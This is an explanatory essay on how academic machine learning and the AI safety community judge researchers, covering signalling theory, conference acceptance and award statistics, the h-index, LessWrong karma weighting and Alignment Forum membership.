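# Credentials, prestige and reputation in academic machine learning and the AI safety community

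## What do credentials, prestige and reputation mean here, and who are the two communities?

Researchers in every field have to decide whose work to read, whom to hire and whose claims to believe. Those in academic machine learning, the discipline behind modern AI, rely largely on doctorates, conference papers, citations, prizes and tenure. The AI safety community, the people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, relies more on standing in online forums, widely read posts, places on company research teams, personal references and a record of having been right early. The two groups study many of the same systems and recruit many of the same people, so the same researcher can look distinguished by one group's standards and unremarkable by the other's.

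Marta and Daniel are two invented researchers. Marta has a doctorate in machine learning, a faculty post, and a dozen papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Daniel has no doctorate. He wrote a long post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers gather, and much of the field has read it. He now works at a frontier laboratory (a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models) on the alignment team, which works to make those models act as people intend.

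A university hiring committee would quickly take Marta seriously from her CV but might not know how to assess Daniel's. A safety non-profit could well do the reverse, since several of its staff argued with Daniel in the comments under his post and one of them used to work with his manager. Marta might wonder whether anyone has ever reviewed Daniel's work, and Daniel might wonder whether Marta's papers bear on the risks that worry him. Both doubts are reasonable, but neither settles who does the better research. As is usual, nobody in the story has read both bodies of work carefully.

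A *marker* is any visible sign that people use to judge a researcher, such as Marta's degree, Daniel's employer, or the points his post received from readers' votes. A *credential* is a marker that an institution formally grants, such as a PhD or tenure. *Prestige* is the esteem a person gains from a position, prize or institution, regardless of the quality of any particular piece of work. Marta gets some from her university and Daniel gets some from his laboratory, and both would keep it after a bad paper. *Reputation* is what people who know someone's work believe about its quality. A *track record* is the set of someone's past claims or forecasts that anyone can check against what happened.

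Prestige and reputation are easy to confuse. Someone who says "She's at a top department, so she must be good" is inferring quality from prestige, while someone who says "I have read her last three papers and they hold up" is reporting her reputation. But a hiring manager who hears the second remark at third hand hasn't read the papers, so her reputation begins to work much like prestige.

### Why people rely on markers

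Nobody can read everything published in their field. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton cited figures showing that a chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that about half the research reports in psychology's core journals were each read by one per cent of psychologists or fewer in their first couple of months.

In principle, a reader should not need to know who wrote a paper. Merton's 1942 norms for science include universalism, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, summarizes as method over authority. Navaie credits mainstream AI with partly putting such norms into practice through public benchmarks, released code, reproducibility checklists and an imperfect peer review. Safety work seems to get less independent checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers,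 Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. Navaie coded the sample alone and had no mainstream sample for comparison, and new papers can rarely cite replications because nobody has had time to run them. Still, few readers of those ten papers probably checked the central claim themselves, so most must have had some other reason to trust it or not.

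Economists have a standard account of why some of these substitutes work. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and learns it only some time after hiring them. The employer can see some things that applicants are able to change at a cost, such as education, and Spence calls these signals. His critical assumption is that a signal can separate strong applicants from weak ones only if the strong can acquire it at a lower cost, where cost includes time and psychological strain as well as money.

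In his numerical example, weak applicants produce 1 and strong applicants produce 2, regardless of education. A quantity *y* of education costs a weak applicant *y* and a strong one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. A weak applicant ends up with 2 − *y\** by studying and 1 by not studying, so weak applicants don't study when *y\** is above 1. A strong applicant who studies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, so studying is worthwhile when *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and experience keeps confirming the employer's belief that educated people are more productive.

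Several of Spence's other results also apply to researchers. A threshold of 1.9 sorts candidates no better than one of 1.1 and takes more effort from the strong ones, so a field can come to demand longer and longer CVs without learning any more from them. A signal may also be informative for one kind of job and useless for another, because the effort of acquiring it may depend on one ability and not the other. A doctorate is plausibly easier for people who can carry a long project alone, but that is weaker evidence of how they would do on a team that ships an experiment every week. In some stable arrangements, everyone gets the qualification because employers assume the worst of anyone without it, so it carries no information. An employer who never hires people without the qualification also never sees evidence that could correct that assumption.

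Spence sets reputation aside because he thinks job seekers enter the market too seldom to build a name for honest reporting. Reputation matters more in a small field where the same people meet year after year, since people will discount the next recommendation from a referee who oversold a candidate. People you already know also take less work to assess. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair describes choosing people for his new team, Dovetail. Choosing someone he already knows is easy, while a stranger's application prompts the thought "Well, now I have to vet you."

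Other markers carry weight because of judgements people have already made, and Merton's paper is the classic source on this. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named the pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in that gospel about giving more to those who already have. Merton found that it occurs mainly when scientists of unequal standing write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. One physicist, while still unknown, watched a famous man get the credit for something each of them had worked out, and later suspected that he was himself getting credit for other people's ideas.

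Merton found the laureates believable because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. That is a fair point, but the interviews are recollections and don't measure how much extra credit a famous name brings.

The effect can be useful to readers. Merton cites a study by the American Psychological Association in which the identity of the authors accounted for 15 to 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of what to read. He notes that eminent scientists often scrap papers that fall short of their own standards, so their names are a reasonable guide to quality. A reader who expects something important also reads more closely and gets more out of the paper. The effect does harm when people judge a paper by its author's name instead of its content. Merton retells the story of a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh that had lost its author's name. A British Association committee took the writer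 for a crank and rejected it, then decided that it had merit after learning who wrote it. Merton conceded that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behave like this.

### How much a marker is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for research posts and 10 per cent of them are strong. Sixty per cent of the strong applicants have a marker such as a paper at a leading conference, and so do 20 per cent of the rest.

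| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the marker | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Does not hold it | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The probability that a holder is strong is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. For someone without the marker it is 40 in 760, about 5 per cent. The marker is useful because it raises the employer's estimate from 10 per cent to 25. But three in four holders are not strong, and an employer who insists on the marker rejects 40 of the 100 strong applicants. Merton describes people in that position as occupants of the "41st chair", a reference to the French Academy, which fixed its membership at forty. His examples include Descartes, Pascal and Molière.

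The result also depends on the share of strong people in the pool. If a fellowship's selection process has raised that share to 30 per cent, someone with the same marker has a 56 per cent chance of being strong. In the original pool, a second marker of equal quality would raise a holder's chance from 25 per cent to 50, provided it is independent of the first. That condition is hard to meet. If a prize leads to an invited talk and the talk leads to a better job, an employer who counts all three has mostly counted the prize three times. The Matthew effect makes such chains likely.

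The numbers are invented, but they show how Marta's and Daniel's judges can disagree without snobbery on either side. A marker's value as evidence depends on how much more often strong people hold it than others do (here three times as often), and judges learn that ratio by watching many holders over many years. The university committee has a sense of the ratio for conference papers but not for forum posts, and the reverse may be true at the non-profit.

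### The two communities

Academic machine learning consists of university researchers and the industry researchers who publish alongside them. They publish more at peer-reviewed conferences than in journals, usually after circulating a preprint. Universities, public research agencies and technology companies fund their work.

Members of the AI safety community work at frontier laboratories, universities, government institutes and non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. Many enter through fellowships, which are paid, mentored research programmes lasting several months. MATS is the best known. Members publish preprints, conference papers and company reports, and also post on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia had told him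 they skipped the usual venues because the people they wanted to talk to were already colleagues, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy.

The companies pay their own staff. Much of the field's other funding has come from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field up to June 2026, puts the point when government funding overtook philanthropy at around 2023. It attributes $159 million of roughly $764 million in itemised grants to the UK's AI Security Institute alone. It covers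 recent years in far more detail than early ones, so it may overstate the newer funding.

Early AI safety work took place both inside and outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent non-profit, around 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For years, however, the subject had no established place in machine learning departments, where, Krueger recalls, most academics considered it "very fringe". Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened only in 2016. By then private donors had started to fund safety work. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and $30 million of the 2017 sum was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

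Cost and speed both drew researchers away from academia. When OpenAI built the first GPT in 2018, a university group could have afforded the hardware. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and researchers who wanted to study the newest systems felt they had to work at the companies building them, although the news site Transformer found that some employees had little more access than academics. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long wait for someone who expects AI to overtake people within a few years.

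Speaking of two communities is a fairly large simplification. Krueger has a professor's academic credentials and also argues on LessWrong. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, noted that AI safety had no conference of its own and met at workshops within the wider field's conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the safety community as one body with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, yet places its members throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Academic habits have also shifted. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, observes that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. The same professor may consider publications when hiring faculty and forum posts when choosing fellows.

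## How does academic machine learning decide who has standing?

Marta, the invented professor, gained her standing in steps, and different people judged her at each one. The professors who choose PhD students judged her first. They considered her grades, her research experience, a statement of what she wanted to work on, and letters from people who had taught or supervised her. Applicants to the strongest departments now often have a conference paper before they start a PhD. The letters probably counted for most, because an undergraduate's paper usually owes a lot to a supervisor, and only the supervisor knows how much. The offer she accepted permanently added her university's and her adviser's names to her CV.

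For the next five or six years, Marta's job was to publish, preferably as first author. In most of machine learning, the first author is whoever did most of the work and the last is the senior researcher who supervised it. Her adviser and potential employers wanted to know how many first-author papers she had at NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

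### Why conferences count for more than journals

In machine learning, as in the rest of computer science, a conference paper is the finished publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a progress report on work that will go to a journal later. Authors submit a complete paper, and several reviewers score it without seeing the authors' names. The authors reply to the reviews, an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision, and the program chairs, who run the review process, make the final decision.

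Machine learning researchers publish at conferences rather than in journals mainly because conferences are faster. A conference decides by a date set in advance, a few months after the submission deadline, while a journal can take a year or more over successive revisions. Conferences also provide an audience. ICML (2026) registered 20,456 people to attend in Seoul in July and ran out of in-person places for the first time. Researchers who publish in the field's respected journals now also come to conferences to find readers. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting "to get increased visibility", 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

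Some institutions name particular conferences in their own rules. The China Computer Federation keeps a list of recommended conferences and journals. In March 2026, after a NeurIPS handbook barred submissions from organisations under US sanctions, the federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from the list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology went further and said its evaluations would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work. NeurIPS apologised within days and rewrote the policy. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and gave one side of the dispute, but the threats only make sense if evaluators had been counting NeurIPS papers.

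Conference submissions have grown very fast. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR's latest fact sheet (2026) reports a rise from 11,603 to 19,525 in a single year. ICML's total doubled between 2020 and 2025, if the 2025 figure is comparable. That figure leaves out papers that the chairs rejected without review, and it comes from their email to authors, as quoted in a forum thread called *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025).

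| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Acceptance rates have changed much less than the number of accepted papers. ICML accepted 21.5 per cent of submissions in 2021 and 26.6 per cent in 2026, while the number of accepted papers rose from 1,184 to 6,552. Most submissions are still rejected, but an ICML paper distinguishes its author much less than it did in 2021 because so many more people have one.

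An acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts withdrawn papers. According to ICLR's (2026) retrospective on its review process, authors withdrew 5,042 of that year's submissions before a decision, many presumably after seeing poor reviews. ICLR accepted 38.9 per cent of the 13,763 papers that did get a decision. Counting the withdrawn papers lowers the rate to about 28 per cent, which is the figure authors tend to quote.

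### Posters, spotlights, orals and prizes

Most accepted papers get a poster, which the authors stand beside for a session to answer questions. Conferences choose a smaller group as spotlights, which usually still get a poster, and an even smaller group as orals, whose authors give a talk. They base the choice on the scores and recommendations of the same reviewers and chairs who accepted the paper, so a spotlight shows how strongly those people liked it but isn't a second opinion.

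Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a third-party tally, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals. About one submission in 280 became an oral. NeurIPS (2025) reports 87 orals, perhaps because it counts its smaller tracks. ICML's chairs described their 313 spotlights in 2025 as the top 2.6 per cent of submissions. For 2026, papers.cool's *ICML.2026* lists 168 orals.

The spotlight and oral labels change from year to year. ICLR had 380 spotlights and 213 orals in 2025, while Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* (2026) shows 223 orals and no spotlights for 2026. A paper that would have been a spotlight in 2025 was a poster in 2026, and a committee comparing two CVs is unlikely to know that. Departments advertise the labels anyway. Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026) puts its one spotlight in the headline.

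Separate committees help choose the best-paper awards, which ICML and ICLR call outstanding papers. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) describes ICLR's process. The program chairs drew up a list of 36 papers, 20 nominated by area chairs and 17 with very high review scores, with one paper in both groups. Each of the 12 committee members read three papers and their reviews, consulted specialists, and could normally put forward at most one, so one member's judgement was enough to eliminate a paper at this stage. Seven members put forward none. The committee voted on the remaining five papers, and the program chairs gave two the award and a third an honourable mention. The committee calls the process "inherently subjective" and admits that it can overlook excellent work.

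ICLR's committee also knew who had written the papers. One member suggested hiding the names, but the conference had already announced its accepted papers and the others thought it would be difficult to arrange. ICML did hide them that year, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Its program chairs cut 53 candidates to 22, partly by guessing which would last and interest people outside a narrow specialism. Eleven committee members then received anonymised copies, two members read each paper, and the whole committee discussed every one. They chose two winners and five honourable mentions, among them a safety paper on training models against lie detectors that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI co-wrote. Merton's story about Lord Rayleigh's manuscript is a reason to prefer ICML's method, though a specialist can often recognise a well-known paper without the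 name on it.

A test-of-time award honours a paper about ten years after it appeared, so its judges have less guessing to do. For 2026, ICML considered every paper it had accepted in 2016. Kilian Weinberger, a 2016 program chair, oversaw a shortlist of eight based on citations and scholarly reputation, so the prize is not independent of either. Leading researchers in each area also gave their views. The winner was *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, which showed how to train an AI system by running many copies of it in parallel. A test-of-time award also comes too late to help anyone get a first job.

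### Internships and the faculty market

Marta probably spent a summer or two of her doctorate at a company. The researchers who choose interns look at papers, ask advisers they know, and often give a coding interview. A good internship gives a student more computing power than her university can, a well-known employer on her CV, and a manager outside her department who can write her a recommendation letter. Companies also recruit at conferences. FrenchWeb's *ICML 2026* (2026) reports that trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities go to ICML to find specialists, and that start-ups treat a paper there as a sign of credibility.

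To apply for a faculty post, Marta sent departments her CV, a research plan, a teaching statement and the names of several people who would write letters. Hiring committees are made up of professors from across computer science, many of whom do not work in machine learning, and a popular opening can attract hundreds of applicants. At this stage a committee has little time to read papers, so it looks at where they were published, who the applicant's adviser was, what the letters contain and which university awarded the doctorate. Only the few applicants who get an interview give a talk, which may be the first time most of the department considers the research itself.

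The university's name matters a great deal. *Quantifying Hierarchy and Dynamics in US Faculty Hiring and Retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) used employment records from 2011 to 2020 for tenured and tenure-track faculty at 368 American universities that award PhDs. Among those who had trained in the United States, 80 per cent had doctorates from 20.4 per cent of the universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained about one in eight of them.

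The well-known figures for computer science alone date from 2015. In *Systematic Inequality and Hierarchy in Faculty Hiring Networks*, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) traced where nearly 19,000 professors in computer science, business and history had trained. A quarter of universities had trained between 71 and 86 per cent of them, depending on the subject. In Slate that year, Joel Warner and Clauset wrote that 18 universities had produced half of all computer science professors.

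Committees' trust in famous names is only one possible explanation for these numbers. Large departments train more people, so some concentration would appear even if committees never looked at a university's name. Strong departments also attract strong applicants and may teach them better. A count of who trained where cannot separate these explanations. The computer science data also come from before most of machine learning's recent growth, when it was a smaller part of computer science.

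### Outside letters and tenure

Tenure is a near-permanent post, and an American university usually decides on it around an assistant professor's sixth year. The department writes to senior researchers elsewhere, preferably people who haven't supervised Marta or written papers with her. It asks what her work has contributed and often how she compares with others at the same stage. These letters are the part of her file closest to reputation in the strict sense, because the writers are supposed to know her work. But an overworked writer may only skim it, and a warm letter from a famous professor tends to carry more weight than one just as warm from someone unknown.

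The file then goes up to university committees and deans, who may be chemists or historians. They cannot judge a machine learning paper, so they rely on the letters, the department's vote, her teaching and grants, and whatever numbers they can compare. The number they are most likely to know is the h-index.

### What the h-index rewards

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. It is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If the papers are ranked from most to least cited, *h* is the last rank at which a paper has at least as many citations as its rank.

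Suppose Marta has six papers with 50, 18, 6, 4, 4 and 1 citations. Her h-index is 4 because she has four papers with at least 4 citations each, but not five with at least 5 each. Someone whose only paper has 100,000 citations has an h-index of 1.

The index therefore rewards a steady output of papers that get some citations, and after a point, more citations to any one paper don't raise it. If Marta's best paper went from 50 citations to 50,000, her index would stay at 4. If the two papers with 4 citations each gained one more, it would rise to 5. The index can't exceed the number of papers someone has written, and it never falls, so it favours people who have been publishing for a long time.

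The h-index also rewards having many co-authors, because each author gets full credit for a paper. If ten researchers each write one paper alone and each paper gathers 20 citations, each researcher has an h-index of 1. If they put all ten names on every paper, each has ten papers with 20 citations and an h-index of 10 for the same work. Few people do anything so blatant, but the head of a large laboratory whose name goes on every student's paper benefits in the same way. Some heads do contribute to every paper, but a tenure committee can't tell which ones from the h-index.

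*Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) mentions self-citation and differences between disciplines among the problems with using citations. It also describes research finding that a citation from an influential scientist soon after publication can hurt a new paper, apparently because later authors cite the famous scientist's paper instead. This resembles Merton's observation that scientists who are already famous get more of the credit.

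### Why the markers have weakened inside the field

Most papers circulate as preprints, so people may have used a paper's method for months by the time a conference decides whether to accept it. A preprint can also defeat anonymous review, because a reviewer who has seen the paper announced on social media knows who wrote it. Some of the most influential work never went through a conference, including the 2020 preprint *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which helped persuade companies to build much larger models.

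Readers badly need help choosing what to read when one conference accepts more than 6,000 papers, and social media provides some. But it favours authors who already have followers, or whose employers do, and a post can spread widely before anybody checks the result. A student with a widely shared preprint may now get more interviews than one whose ICML poster drew little attention, and can get them before the preprint is reviewed.

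Industry salaries have mostly affected the later steps. In the United States and Canada, industry and universities each took about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2011. By 2022 industry took about 71 per cent and universities 20, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. When so many researchers never apply for a faculty job, the lack of one is weak evidence about them.

Spence's model of signalling shows how high outside salaries could weaken tenure in particular. In his example, any threshold *y* between 1 and 2 kept the weak candidates out and the strong ones in. Suppose that pursuing the qualification also means giving up some outside pay, *f*, and that only the strong have such offers. A strong candidate ends up with 2 − *y*/2 − *f* by pursuing the qualification and 1 otherwise, so pursuing it is worthwhile only if *y* is below 2 − 2*f*. To keep the weak out, *y* still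 has to be above 1. Once *f* is more than a half, no value of *y* does both, so the strong leave and tenure no longer distinguishes them.

Real professors have reasons to stay that the model leaves out, such as freedom to choose their own problems, and some also hold a company post. The argument also applies much less to conference papers, which companies look for too. Company researchers may stop publishing if their employer wants to keep its methods secret, and their CVs then show little more than the employer's name.

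### The case for the system

Even so, academic markers have the great advantage that outsiders can check them. A dean, a government funder or a visa officer can look up whether NeurIPS accepted Marta's paper and what share of submissions it accepted that year, without knowing her friends or following the arguments in her field. They may overrate what they find, but a rival who suspects that she has exaggerated can look up the same facts.

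The system also forces some outside checking. Before a paper counts, its authors have to answer objections from several reviewers they did not choose. This sometimes catches problems. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected some high-scoring papers because an area chair had found serious flaws that the reviewers missed.

The checking is uneven, though. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers for its main track that year, and its chairs acknowledge that recruiting so many brings in less experienced people. They noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. The chairs also gave less weight to reviewers' bids for the papers they wanted, because some reviewers had used bids to help each other. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its current handbook that false declarations of conflicts of interest may lead to rejection.

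Reviewers may not do the reading themselves. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an experiment at ICML 2026, where he was a program chair. The conference assigned reviewers to a policy that either banned AI language models or allowed limited help from them, and it did this at random for a subset of reviewers and papers. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In a later survey, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using a model anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, and some who broke the rule presumably didn't reply or didn't admit it. Because reviewers broke the ban so often, the experiment can't show what decisions would look like if they didn't use the models.

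Newcomers can enter the field because anyone can submit a paper without an invitation, and reviewers who can't see the names can't hold an unknown university against the author. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which cover research on language, share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. According to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38 per cent of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. The service presents that figure as part of a reviewing crisis, since some submissions were spam and there are too few reviewers.

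The organisers' remedies make entry harder. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits every author to 20 papers and "new authors", a category that depends on past publication, to one. That still leaves newcomers a way in, since one good paper is enough to start a career. ACL Rolling Review's rule, in force from October 2026, is harder on people without connections. Submissions that don't come with a qualified reviewer or chair go into a lottery for whatever reviewing capacity is left. Students can ask an adviser who qualifies, but someone working alone has to rely on the lottery until they qualify as a reviewer themselves.

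## How does the AI safety community decide who has standing?

Someone who works alone, and so depends on ACL Rolling Review's lottery, can publish the same argument on LessWrong within a day or two. Moderators review a new user's first post but don't require a degree or a qualified co-author, and alignment staff from the frontier laboratories may reply in the comments. Daniel, the invented researcher with no doctorate, started this way, and most of the markers of standing he has gained since come from readers and colleagues.

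In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors study this culture from the outside. They examine its forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that the community's recruiting and research sustain each other. Their opening example is an undergraduate who joins a student group, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company, and reads safety papers posted on the forums in their spare time. Such a person probably also learns whom to take seriously from the places that recruited them.

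Navaie cites the study's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which risks leaving everyone with the same assumptions. Ahmed is a critic of the field. According to the hosts of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community sustains itself by creating its own sense of urgency. But her point about trust doesn't depend on that view, and the people who run the community's institutions say much the same when they explain whom they admit.

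### Karma

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the points an author receives are their karma. Users with more karma have heavier votes. A normal vote takes one click and is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, and LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists its value at each karma level.

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
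|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

LessWrong last edited that page in April 2024. The EA Forum, the main forum of effective altruism, lists the same figures. According to an older description, some users' normal votes were worth 3 points. A commenter in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* compared that description with LessWrong's code and concluded that the 3-point normal vote no longer existed.

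A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma is worth 10 points, as much as the normal votes of ten newcomers. Newcomers can cast strong votes too, but these are worth only 1 point until the voter has 10 karma. A user's first 1,000 karma raises their strong vote from 1 point to 6, and the next 99,000 add only 7 more.

A LessWrong user noted that the site by default gives each post a strong upvote from its author, so a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10 points and a newcomer's starts with 1.

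Karma also rewards volume. If Daniel's famous post earned him 400 points and he wrote nothing else, his strong vote is worth 4. A regular who has written 500 comments averaging 5 points each has 2,500 karma and a strong vote worth 7. Karma is more like a total citation count than an h-index, because one very popular post or many minor ones can raise it without limit.

Users have complained about weighted votes for years, most commonly that they encourage groupthink. People gain karma by writing what existing readers like, so the heaviest votes tend to belong to those who already share the site's outlook. Suppose seven people with a little over 1,000 karma give a comment normal upvotes, adding 14 points, and three people with 5,000 karma each cast strong downvotes, subtracting 24. Leaving out the author's own vote, the comment ends on −10, low enough for a forum to hide it, although most of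 the voters liked it. The seven could have outweighed the downvotes by casting strong votes, but people who mildly approve of a comment seldom bother.

Karma scores also inflate over time. If 50 regular readers who each have 500 karma strong-upvote a post, it gets 250 points. A few years later, when they each have 5,000 karma, their strong upvotes give a post 400 points. The audience has grown too, so a 2025 post impressed a smaller share of readers than a 2012 post with the same score.

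Marta would instead object that, because she has never posted on LessWrong, she would have a newcomer's vote in a discussion of her own papers, while a regular who had only skimmed them might have a strong vote worth eight times as much. Busy people with successful careers elsewhere are the least likely to spend years building karma, and some EA Forum users have objected that the system favours people who have less valuable uses for their time.

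Defenders reply that the heavier votes belong to better-informed people. Toby Tremlett made this case in *Poll*, a 2025 EA Forum thread on whether users with more karma should have more powerful votes. He called karma an imperfect but very helpful measure of how useful a writer has been to the forum, and said that it correlates fairly well with good taste in posts. He added that he usually agrees with the negative scores he sees on posts, and that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable. As one LessWrong user remembers it, votes were weighted partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site.

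Tremlett's agreement with the results is weak evidence, because someone who has done well on a forum probably shares its tastes. He conceded that the system could go wrong if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy that newer users wanted to leave behind. The need to guard against trolls and sudden crowds is a better argument, but it only justifies increasing voting power at the bottom of the scale. A forum could stop the increase at 100 karma, as one user proposed, and still give a troll with a new account much less say than an established member. To justify raising a vote from 6 points to 16, a defender has to believe that someone with 500,000 karma judges posts better than someone with 1,000.

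Much of the voting power also goes unused. One LessWrong user's voting history showed strong votes on no more than about 2 per cent of comments in six weeks and a strong downvote on only one post, though the user often cast strong votes in community controversies. If others do the same, vote weighting has the most effect in arguments about the community's own norms, where it also most favours the established view. LessWrong does let readers mark agreement separately from quality, so they can reject a comment's conclusion without reducing its author's karma.

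### Membership of the Alignment Forum

High karma on LessWrong doesn't show that someone knows about alignment, since users can earn it by writing about philosophy or how to think clearly. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018, limits both the subject of posts and who can post. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, but only a small group of members can post to the forum freely. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), gives the number of members as between 50 and 100. Several hundred researchers had contributed by then, so most contributors were not members.

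Members of the AI Alignment Forum can post and comment there without review, and can promote anyone's post or comment from LessWrong to the forum. Because members can promote other people's work, working on alignment for a living isn't enough to get in, "even if you are doing really great work", as the page puts it. A member is more like an area chair at a conference than an author whose paper was accepted. People usually get in by writing good alignment posts on LessWrong until members have promoted several of them. The administrators then tend to offer membership only if several existing members are excited about the person's work.

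*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) is a public complaint by a researcher who had been refused membership. The researcher and a co-author had written a review summarising 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The forum published the review, but the researcher could not answer comments there. Three membership applications went unanswered, and the researcher reached the team only through a personal contact.

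An administrator apologised and said that a bug had blocked the replies. The team read the application forms only when it next decided whom to invite, and it "basically never" invited anyone it did not trust a great deal or who lacked a long record of good alignment work. Almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum had said they would not take part in an open one, because open forums are usually so poor. The administrator thought restricted membership was nearly all the forum offered these researchers.

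The researcher accepted that the bar could be high, but asked where it was, either as an acceptance rate or through examples of track records that had been good enough. The two also disagreed about what it means for a discussion to be closed. The administrator pointed out that anyone can read the forum and comment through LessWrong, which makes alignment research more public than most academic fields. The researcher replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and, if it is accepted, take part on equal terms. The researcher had also found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum.

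I think the researcher had the stronger case. A conference tells rejected authors what the reviewers objected to and publishes its acceptance rate, so they have some idea how close they came. Someone waiting for an invitation gets no such information. The administrator's practical worry was also reasonable, since queues and trial memberships need moderators and the team was short of people. In August 2021 the forum began accepting posts directly from non-members, subject to review, but membership was still by invitation.

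The complaint also warned the forum against looking like an "old boys' club". Members at the time came from a few organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, or collaborated with them. An administrator once told a new member that someone might get in because the administrator recognised their name from good alignment work, or because they attended an event whose attendees the team thought should belong. A newcomer in Berkeley is more likely to meet either condition than one in Nairobi.

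Forum membership is much stronger evidence that someone is a good alignment researcher than non-membership is that they aren't. For example, if 30 per cent of researchers are strong, and 10 per cent of the strong ones and 1 per cent of the others are members, a member has an 81 per cent chance of being strong. A non-member's chance only falls from 30 to 28 per cent. Many excellent researchers never write forum posts, so nobody should hold the lack of an invitation against them.

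### Widely read posts

For most people in the community, one memorable post does more for their standing than years of karma. Critics respond underneath the post, rather than in private as a paper's reviewers usually do, so readers can see how the author handles criticism and judge how they think under pressure. A list of publications doesn't show this. A post that coins a useful phrase also reminds people of its author whenever someone links to it.

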